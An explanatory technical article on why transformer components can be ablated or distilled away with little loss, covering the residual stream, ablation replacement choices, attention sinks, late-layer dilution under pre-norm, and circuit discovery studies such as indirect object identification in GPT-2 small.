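# Circuit ablation and distillation: why parts of a transformer can be removed while its performance is kept

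## Circuits, ablation and distillation: the terms and the claim

Transformers are the neural networks behind current large language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Two common ways to get a smaller transformer from a large one are to remove parts of the trained model and to train a small model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Both work better than the original's size would suggest. Large models often keep their scores on standard tests after losing some of their parts, and distilled models often perform nearly as well as the models they imitate.

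A common explanation for both facts is that much of a large model does little, so a smaller model can hold what matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, counts successful pruning and distillation among the evidence that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Engineers act on similar reasoning. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), the developers of a medical voice assistant cut "redundant" late layers from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, leaving a "student" with 300 billion, which they trained further to repair the damage. Whether the explanation is right depends on what it means for a part to do little, which in turn depends on how the parts of a transformer fit together.

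### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. Its output at each token is a weighted mix of information from that token and earlier ones. An MLP works on each position separately. Some models split the MLP into many experts and run only a few of them on each token. Here, a component is any part that one can remove as a unit, such as a head, an MLP, an expert, a whole layer or a single weight.

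Removal is practical because the components add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer the stream is therefore

token embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs,

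where the embedding is the vector with which the token started. A final matrix turns this sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Because each component adds its output to the vector, deleting one only removes a term from a sum. Later components still receive a vector of the right length, containing everything the other components added. If each layer replaced the vector instead, deleting one would leave the next with nothing to work on. The heads within a layer do not depend on each other either. Elhage and colleagues show this by rewriting the usual formula, which stacks the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one matrix, as a sum with one term per head.

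Deleting a component also changes the outputs of components in later layers, because they take their input from the altered stream. The full effect of a deletion is therefore the missing term plus all the changes that result from its absence. Transformers also rescale the stream before each component takes its input. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so a missing term slightly changes the size of all the others.

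### Circuits, pruning and ablation

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as finding the name that should complete a sentence. Researchers test a proposed circuit by removing it to see whether the behaviour breaks, and by removing everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. Ablation is an experiment in which the researcher replaces a component's output while the model runs and measures what changes. Pruning permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller, with or without retraining afterwards.

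Ablation has to replace a component's output in the sum with some other value, and a transformer has no natural null value for that output, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

The choice can matter more than the component does. Suppose a head writes a single number into the stream, 11 if the text is about Rome and 9 if it is about Paris. A later component subtracts 10 and adds the difference to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" in the logits. On a text about Rome, three experimenters would get three answers:

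| Replacement | Head's output | Lead of "Rome" | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 | – |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample, from a Paris text | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 11 |

Replacing the head's output with its mean removes the information about the city. Resampling puts false information in its place. Replacing the output with zero also removes the constant 10 that the later component depends on, which gives that component an input unlike anything in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the added disturbance "spoofing". To separate them, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant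 did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. On this one task, most of the harm measured by the usual methods came from the disturbance.

Replacing a component's outputs with values from random inputs can do more damage than setting them to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the individual attention values in Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with means and 48% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random inputs. Means and zeros gave similar results because most of these values centre on zero. When *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) ablated weights instead of outputs, replacing them with the average of their matrix gave nearly the same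 results as setting them to zero.

Tests that keep a circuit and remove the rest are more fragile. Oskin traced circuits in a twelve-layer model and replaced the removed activations with zero, mean or resampled values. Removing the circuit changed the prediction in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases, respectively, while keeping only the circuit preserved it in 33%, 5% and 3%. The 33% for zeroing is misleadingly high because much of the model's internal output makes the predicted token less likely, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that effect too.

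Zero ablation and mean ablation are both reasonable models of pruning when testing whether a part can be removed. Setting a head's output to zero has the same effect as removing the head, and replacing the output with its mean only requires storing a constant, which takes almost no space. Replacing the output with a resampled value doesn't correspond to any smaller model.

The result of an ablation depends on the inputs as well as the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every test prompt is in English, a component that signals that the text is English keeps its usual output under mean ablation, so it looks unnecessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore limits the conclusions from such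 experiments to the kind of prompt tested.

A large effect can also be misleading, because removing almost anything does some damage. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) therefore compare removing each circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and mix of heads and MLPs. Removing the circuit generally did more damage. But a component can be important without being specific to the task under study. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits.

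### Distillation

In distillation the large model is the teacher and the small one the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Ordinary training uses a hard label, the single token that occurred in the text. Distillation uses a soft label, the teacher's probabilities over all possible next tokens. Hinton and colleagues first flatten these with a temperature T, which divides every logit z before the softmax:

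pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. At T = 2, a teacher that gave three candidate tokens 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives them 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely tokens count for more in training. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher but is used at T = 1. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal by a factor of roughly T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the signal by T² when combining it with an ordinary loss on the true labels.

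The loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student: for each token, the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, summed over the vocabulary. Take the teacher above at T = 1, and a student that gives the same tokens 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.236 − 0.046 − 0.069 ≈ 0.12 nats

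A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The loss would be zero if the two models gave every token the same probability. Its gradient pushes each of the student's logits by the difference between the two probabilities, up by 0.20 for the first token and down by 0.05 and 0.15 for the others. A hard label for the first token would push the logits by +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20, so the largest downward push would fall on the second token, which is a plausible continuation under the teacher's distribution. Differences like this are the starting point for explanations of why soft labels help.

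Many developers use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which the teacher generates text and the student trains on it with hard labels. The two methods are related because minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student is equivalent to supervised learning on the teacher's samples, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes. In the example, the teacher would write the first token 70% of the time, the second 25% and the third 5%, so over many samples the hard-label pushes again average +0.20, −0.05 and −0.15. A single text contains only one draw per position, so the signal is noisier, and any filtering of the text changes what the student learns to match. However, this method doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher and student don't need to share a vocabulary.

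The student can also generate the text while the teacher supplies probabilities for it, and the two models can swap roles in the KL formula. The swapped version, reverse KL, is 0.16 nats in the example and penalises the student mainly for giving high probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these choices separately while distilling Llama models with eight billion parameters into students with one billion. The usual KL direction gave 71–73% accuracy on three reasoning tasks, whichever model generated the text and at both learning rates tested. Reverse KL gave between 35% and 72%, depending on these settings.

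### The claim in three steps

The common explanation contains three statements that experiments can test separately:

1. The large model has parts that one can remove with little loss.
2. Therefore a smaller network can compute nearly the same function.
3. Therefore distillation finds that network.

Being able to remove parts of a model does not guarantee that a smaller model can match it. A model may work without any one of ten layers but fail when all ten are removed. Or removing the parts may do little harm by the measure used but more by others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public model made from Llama 3.1 by removing half the layers, chosen to reduce accuracy least, and then distilling on about 94 billion tokens with the full model as teacher. The smaller model keeps 49% of the original score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,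 and 34% on the programming test MBPP+. The result shows that removing layers that seem unimportant by one measure can greatly reduce performance on another. It does not prove that a network of that size must fail, because this was not a controlled experiment and better data might have recovered more.

Training may not find a suitable small network even when one exists. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that the teacher's own weights would be a perfect match. Small networks trained on handwritten digits agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images. Larger image classifiers matched their teachers much less closely. A main reason was that optimisation failed to make the students match their teachers even on the training data. Some of these students were still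 more accurate than their teachers, so a high test score doesn't show that a student has copied its teacher closely.

*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that students of the largest image classifiers matched their teachers worst and had the lowest accuracy, and attributed this to the students' limited capacity. But a poor match alone doesn't show whether the student was too small or the training failed.

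Distillation can also succeed when nobody has shown that the teacher has removable parts. In an experiment on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after training with soft labels, while the larger teacher made 67. The small network could therefore represent a much better function than ordinary training had found, although part of the gain may have come from regularisation (protection against overfitting), which it otherwise lacked. The experiment doesn't establish whether any of the teacher's units were redundant.

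The standard distillation loss uses the teacher's outputs, not its internal computation, and *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes the usual procedure as "behavioral mimicry". A successful student therefore need not be a copy of the teacher with the unneeded components removed. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 with its distilled version and found that the student had reorganised and merged some of the teacher's components and dropped others.

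### Why a part can be removable

The simplest case is an unused part, which writes almost nothing on any ordinary input. A head can be unused because it gives nearly all its attention to an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that carries little information. The head's output should then be small even before ablation, and removing it, alone or with other unused parts, should not hurt performance on any test. This has to be checked on many inputs, since a head that is inactive on one text may be active on another. If most removable parts were unused, we could safely infer that a smaller network would perform as well, because deleting those parts would produce one.

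A duplicated part does work that another component does as well. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. If a later component responds when either of two heads is active, ablating one head changes nothing, but ablating both removes the response. Both heads would therefore seem useless in tests that ablate one component at a time, and an engineer who relied on those tests would wrongly delete both. A smaller network could still do the job with one copy. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact duplicates in large language models, where contributions to the same effect usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

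Other parts are rarely used, and the test does not include the inputs that need them. For example, removing a component that tracks brackets in computer code should have no effect on a geography quiz but a clear effect on code. A smaller network without this component would match the large model's score on the quiz without computing the same function. Distillation on text without code would not reveal the difference either, because the loss never covers the inputs on which teacher and student disagree.

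Finally, a component may do important work and still seem dispensable because others compensate for its loss. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over part of a task when the heads that normally perform it are removed. Recording a head's output before and after the ablation can show whether it is a backup, whose output changes, or a duplicate, which was already doing the work. Holding the later components at their original outputs should show the full effect of the removal. Compensation is weaker evidence than an unused part that a smaller network would suffice, because it depends on components that deeper pruning may also remove.

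## Theory: why training leaves heads and layers that write almost nothing

The safest parts to remove are those that write almost nothing, and ordinary training produces them in two ways. An attention head can learn to put most of its attention on an attention sink, which makes its output small. A late layer can produce an output of ordinary size but barely change the residual stream, because the stream has grown much larger than that output. Both effects follow from design choices that most large language models share, so researchers can test these explanations by changing the design and retraining.

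### How an attention sink silences a head

A head scores each token, applies softmax to the scores to get attention weights, and adds up the tokens' value vectors in proportion to those weights. A token's value vector here means what the head would add to the stream if it attended to that token alone. Softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even on text where any output from it would make the prediction worse.

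It does least harm on a token with a tiny value vector. Suppose the first token's value vector has norm (length) 0.01 and every other token's has norm 1. If the head puts a weight of 0.95 on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.05 over the others, the norm of its output is at most

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

or about 6% of what it would write by attending to a single ordinary token. The small value vector matters as much as the large weight. If the first token's value vector also had norm 1, the head would add a vector of norm at least 0.90 at every position. Heavy attention to the first token is therefore not enough to show that a head is inactive.

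In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found both features together in Llama 3.1 8B and reproduced them in a model small enough to analyse. They trained a transformer with one head and one MLP on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next one copied the character before the trigger. The trained MLP predicted what followed ordinary characters, and the head did the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and otherwise to the start token, whose value vector had become small. Setting the head's output to zero made the copying worse than random guessing but left the ordinary predictions unaffected.

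The model had almost mastered both tasks after about 1,000 training steps, yet the start token's attention score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mutual reinforcement. Training shifts weight towards the token with the smallest value vector. Once most of the weight is there, anything left in that vector disturbs nearly every prediction, so training shrinks it further. In a simplified version of the model, with the start token's value vector held constant, the upward pull on its score α weakens in proportion to e^(−2α). Solving

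dα/dt = c·e^(−2α)

gives α ≈ ½ ln t plus a constant, where t is training time. The score rises ever more slowly but never stops.

In this simplified model, the head can also be harmless when the start token's score is low, if that token's value vector cancels the contributions of all the other tokens. But this cancellation works only because the model treats the number of times each character occurs as fixed, so it would fail on varied text. A strong sink, which puts a large weight on a near-zero vector, keeps the head harmless whatever the other tokens are.

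*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models must form sinks to solve a related task accurately. In this task, the right output depends on whether the current token is a trigger. A single layer of softmax attention that solves it must form a sink at every position without a trigger, and a deeper softmax model must form at least one sink. The paper also proves that a model can solve the task without any sink if it replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zeros and does not force the weights to sum to one.

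### Heads that are dormant on only some texts

In the character model, the same head is active at some positions and dormant at others. Guo and colleagues found this in full-sized models too. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to the sink on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the model's loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its pattern is easy to interpret, but many others also switch with the type of text. A head like this would seem unused if it were tested only on encyclopedia text.

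The training history of OLMo 7B, a large open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, also fits this account. In layer 24, the share of attention going to sink tokens rose quickly to between 90% and 100% and stayed there, while the value vectors of those tokens shrank until they were much smaller than those of other tokens. Guo and colleagues measured this on one short prompt, so the result is better evidence for the order of events than for how many heads are dormant.

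### Architectures without sinks

If sinks exist only because softmax gives heads no other way to write nothing, then giving them one should remove the sinks without making the model worse. ReLU attention did this in the character task. The start token's score never rose, its value vector never shrank, and the model still reached the best possible accuracy on both tasks within 200 steps. Guo and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which sigmoid attention, which also doesn't require weights to sum to one, prevented sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters.

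*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different change at larger scale. This change keeps softmax but multiplies the attention output by a gate, which is a set of factors computed from the current token. Many of these factors are close to zero. The ordinary and mixture-of-experts models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens did not develop a sink, and they performed better than models without the gate.

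The gate also lets a head write nothing. It shuts off much of the attention output, depending on the input, so the inactivity remains without the sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* also attributes part of the performance gain to the gate's non-linearity, which lets attention compute functions that it otherwise could not. The gain therefore doesn't show how much capacity the sinks had wasted, if any. The result supports the view that a head benefits from being able to write nothing, and that softmax allows this only indirectly.

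### Reviving collapsed heads in BLOOM

A more direct way to look for wasted capacity is to retrain inactive heads. Schallon tried this in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), using BLOOM, a family of multilingual models in which 31–44% of heads are "collapsed", meaning that they give most of their attention to the first token. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, Schallon gave 147 heads new random query, key and value weights, in two rounds. Schallon set their output weights to zero at the start, so that they would not disturb the rest of the model, and trained only these heads. The share of all heads with normal attention patterns rose from 63% to 98.7%. Training the collapsed heads without the random restart restored none of them.

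The heads can therefore produce other attention patterns, but it is much less clear that the model improved. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. It fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the small training corpus, but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve varied prompts outside the corpus and from 32.42 to 74.11 on general web text. A second model, whose restarted heads were trained on web text, improved to 29.30 on other web text but worsened to 29.59 on the prompts.

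Schallon interprets these numbers as specialisation to the training text and concludes that the heads were dormant capacity. However, ordinary fine-tuning on a small corpus would produce the same pattern, and Schallon gives no perplexity for a model fine-tuned without the restart. When Schallon also restarted a group of 18 heads, most of them healthy, training perplexity fell further, to 12.70, before overfitting pushed it above its original level. If restarting working heads helps too, the gain may come from fitting the corpus rather than from using idle heads.

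BLOOM encodes position with ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Schallon's table shows that the collapsed heads have the weakest penalties, although the paper attributes the sinks to the heads with the steepest. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.39 for the last head in each layer, which belongs to the collapsed group, and 70.71 for the first head, which doesn't. On a long text the first token is the most distant, so a head with a steep penalty could hardly attend to it. The pattern fits the softmax account better, because the sinks formed in the heads that could reach the first token.

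*When Attention Goes Blind* reports a separate fault in ALiBi, whose penalties can become so large that the computer rounds many attention weights to zero. Tests can easily miss this loss of attention. In models with 148 million parameters, it had only a minor effect on standard benchmarks but could substantially impair the retrieval of tokens from the text.

### Why late layers change the stream less

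The second mechanism affects whole layers. Most current language models rescale only the copy of the stream that each attention or MLP block takes as input, a design called pre-layer normalisation, or pre-norm:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(norm(xₗ)).

The rescaling gives the copy a standard size, so a block's output does not automatically grow along with the stream.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a simple case in which every layer adds an independent random vector of norm 1. Independent random directions are perpendicular on average, so the squared norms add up, and after L layers the stream has a norm of about √L. After four layers the norm is 2, and the next update is half as long as the stream. After 64 layers the norm is 8, and the next update is only an eighth as long as the stream. That update lengthens the stream to √65 ≈ 8.06 and turns it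 by about seven degrees. The layer would need an output of norm 8 to overwrite what is there. Late layers in trained models, however, write longer vectors, probably because of a learned gain that multiplies the normalised copy of the stream.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, analysed a more general case. They assume that the stream and the weights at every layer follow independent normal distributions with mean zero. The variance of the stream then grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially. They also derive a limit on how strongly a small change at the first layer can affect the last, which is a product with one factor per layer:

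(1 + A/σ₁ + B/σ₁²) × (1 + A/σ₂ + B/σ₂²) × …

Here σₗ is the standard deviation of the stream at layer l, and A and B are constants. In each factor, the 1 stands for the stream passing through unchanged, and the other terms are the most the layer can add. If the variance grows exponentially, these additions shrink so fast that the product stays below a fixed number however deep the model is, and very late layers do little more than pass the stream along.

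This conclusion depends heavily on how fast the variance grows. In a 64-layer model, the second half of the layers supplies about a third of the sum of the A/σ terms if the variance equals the layer number, as in the example with unit updates. If the variance is multiplied by e ≈ 2.72 at every layer, the second half supplies about one ten-millionth. Sun and colleagues describe the growth as sub-exponential, so the theorem covers an extreme that real models need not reach. The independence assumption is also doubtful after training, because each layer's weights have adapted to the stream that the layer receives.

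Their experiments support the role of normalisation more directly. They trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation took place. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, which rescales the stream itself after every addition, the early layers were dispensable and the late layers mattered more.

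In *GatePrune*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) give another reason why late attention can be unimportant. Their "attention suppression hypothesis" is that early layers move most of the information between tokens, so late attention layers learn to make their outputs small. As evidence, they divide the norm of each attention layer's output by the norm of the residual stream entering that layer. In three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, this ratio starts high, levels off in the middle layers and falls towards zero near the end.

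But the ratio would also fall if the attention output kept its size and only the stream grew. Tracking the norm of the output alone through training would separate the two explanations, by showing whether the output shrinks. Saikumar and Varghese measured finished models, so their evidence is consistent with learned suppression but doesn't establish it. Their hypothesis also doesn't require sinks. Their pruning method identifies layers whose query and key weights are too weak to distinguish between tokens. Such a layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, whereas a sink concentrates it on one token. As they acknowledge, evenly spread attention can still produce a large output, because the average of the value vectors need not be small.

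### Changing how the stream grows

If the growth of the residual stream weakens late layers, slowing it should make them more important. Sun and colleagues tried this with LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised copy of the stream at layer l by √l. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer fell from as much as 175 to about 25, and removing late layers reduced accuracy more than it did without the scaling. In a one-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71.

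*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) could not confirm the explanation. By its three measures, LayerNorm Scaling did not increase the use of late layers and concentrated computation in earlier ones. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their depth more. A lower loss therefore doesn't prove that a method has increased the use of late layers.

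Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, go further and argue that the stream's growth is not a defect. In 16 pretrained models, they found that the learned gain in front of the MLP tends to rise with depth. Their method replaces the separate gains with a shared one that varies smoothly from layer to layer, and adds a similar gain to each block's output. After training, the gains reduced the blocks' inputs and amplified their outputs, which made the variance of the stream 4 to 100 times larger than usual. They also trained narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers, and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, but with LayerRoPE the loss kept falling almost all the way to 512. As the unit-update example would suggest, a large stream does not seem to stop a model from using its depth when the updates are large as well.

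*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how many layers matter as a model gets deeper. The researchers trained models that differed only in their number of layers, then replaced each layer in turn with the linear function that best approximated it. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers | Perplexity |
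|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

Going from 12 layers to 32 added 20 layers but only six effective ones. That count treats all 12 layers of the smaller model as effective, whereas the text of Muhtar and colleagues puts the share at 75%, which would be nine layers. The other layers are not necessarily idle, because the test checks only whether a linear function could replace the layer. A layer that performs a necessary linear step would fail the test, but deleting it would still harm the model.

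The same researchers then tested several changes that make a network sparser, meaning that fewer of its weights or connections take part in a computation. Moderate weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the variance of the stream, raised the number of effective layers from 12 to 13 out of 16 and cut perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83. Ten times as much decay lowered the variance further, but the number of effective layers fell to 11 and perplexity rose to 15.55, so low variance alone is not enough to keep layers effective. Replacing the MLPs with experts raised the count from 13 to 15, although the model with experts had seven billion parameters in total and the ordinary one had one billion. In a 32-layer model, a combination of longer training texts, weight decay, shared attention keys and values, and experts raised the effective share from 53% to 75%. These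 results show that the number of low-effect layers depends on how a model is trained, but each change alters much more than variance, and many of the differences are only one or two layers.

### Whether near-identity layers are wasted

A layer that changes the stream only slightly has an advantage during training. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) studied untrained residual networks without attention. In pre-norm networks, the stream already grew with the square root of depth, so the dilution of late layers does not have to be learned. Everett also measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a change to the input can still affect the output. Each block reduces this rank, while the unchanged stream that bypasses the block preserves it. The rank levels off in pre-norm networks because late blocks contribute relatively little, but it can collapse in post-norm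 networks, where every block keeps its full influence.

On a simple image-classification task, pre-norm networks trained successfully at every depth and initial weight scale that Everett tried, while deep post-norm networks with large initial weights fell to chance accuracy. Weak late layers are thus partly a side effect of making deep models trainable, though the LayerRoPE results suggest that they need not be so weak.

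Layers with small, similar effects may also be useful together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers. The proposed reason is that similar layers reduce error by averaging, much as the mean of many noisy measurements is more accurate than one. Under this rule, a model with 31 layers would have about 3% more of this loss than a model with 32, while a model with 16 would have twice as much. This shows how each layer could seem nearly unnecessary even in a model that needs most of them. However, the rule compares models trained at different depths, so it can't predict the damage from removing layers from a trained model.

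## Circuit studies: how much of a model one task uses

Some heads are dormant on one kind of text and active on another, so how much of a model matters depends on what the model is doing. Circuit studies look for the smallest part of a model that can still do a single task. On one logic task, a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama comes close to its full accuracy with fewer than 1,500 of its 3.9 million internal connections. The other connections are not necessarily redundant, because other tasks may need them.

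### How to find a circuit

Researchers first choose a task, usually a set of prompts with known answers, and a score. They then pick a candidate set of components or connections, ablate everything outside it and compute the score again. They look for the smallest set that keeps the score close to the full model's. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to another. Removing an edge takes the first component's output out of the second's input but leaves it available to all the others.

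Researchers cannot test every possible set of components, because the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. They instead trace circuits by hand, remove edges one at a time, or use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. All these methods can miss a smaller circuit, so the published sizes are upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

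The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model must continue a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

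Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeated name |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by a second route |
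| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell only to 3.10, or 87% of the original. The circuit contains 18% of the model's heads, but each head is included only at certain token positions, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

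However, all the MLPs kept running. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven of these together reduced the score to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

The 87% is also not proof that the circuit is complete, because a simpler circuit with about half as many heads matched the full model about as well. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two scores stayed close. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets whose removal left the scores up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original score. The 26-head circuit therefore captures the main mechanism well but leaves out other parts that can affect the result.

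### How few connections are enough

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. They gave the edge from component j to component i a number zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers while keeping the model's weights fixed. Component i then receives

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is component j's output on the real prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. Training rewards predictions close to the full model's and pushes most of the numbers towards zero. At the end, each is rounded to 0 or 1. On IOI, this method found a circuit that was as faithful as the one from an earlier method but had 2.65 times fewer edges.

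Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to Code Llama 13B, which had to evaluate logical expressions built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". They searched for one circuit with written instructions in the prompt and another with three worked examples:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
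| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges, but this doesn't mean that 99.96% of the model could be deleted, because a head with a single remaining edge may still need all its weights. The removed edges also continue to carry information from the altered prompt, which is another logical expression. They can therefore still signal that the answer should be "True" or "False", and the circuit only has to supply what distinguishes the two prompts.

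Circuits need many more edges when the values of removed edges are replaced with zeros than when they are replaced with values from altered prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, compared the two by running the earlier method on IOI in GPT-2. The circuits averaged 353 edges and were 91% accurate with values from altered prompts, compared with 2,195 edges and 88% accuracy with zeros.

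Circuit size also depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit has to reproduce. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an IOI circuit needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness to the full model, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A small circuit can therefore reproduce most of a behaviour, but reproducing the last few per cent takes many more edges.

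Some tests also leave more of the model intact than the circuit they are meant to test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

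### Several circuits for one task

If a model contained two copies of the same mechanism, a search should be able to find two separate circuits for one task. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the search with a penalty on edges that earlier circuits had used. They found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that always scored the right name above the wrong one, even with all other edges set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as random sets of the same sizes would share. Twenty circuits found this way had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

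Removing the first circuit from the full model lowers accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 edges of the second remain, so the circuits are not simply spare copies. To see how this can happen, suppose 50 components each add 1 to the lead of the right name and 40 each subtract 1, for a total lead of 10. Any ten of the helpful components would produce the same lead on their own, so the model contains five separate "circuits". But removing any one of them leaves 40 components on each side and no lead. Chen and colleagues give a related explanation, in which many different selections of small contributions add up to nearly the same result.

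In this example, a network with ten components would do the task as well as the one with 90. The components that subtract from the lead might still help on other prompts, where the repeated name is the right answer.

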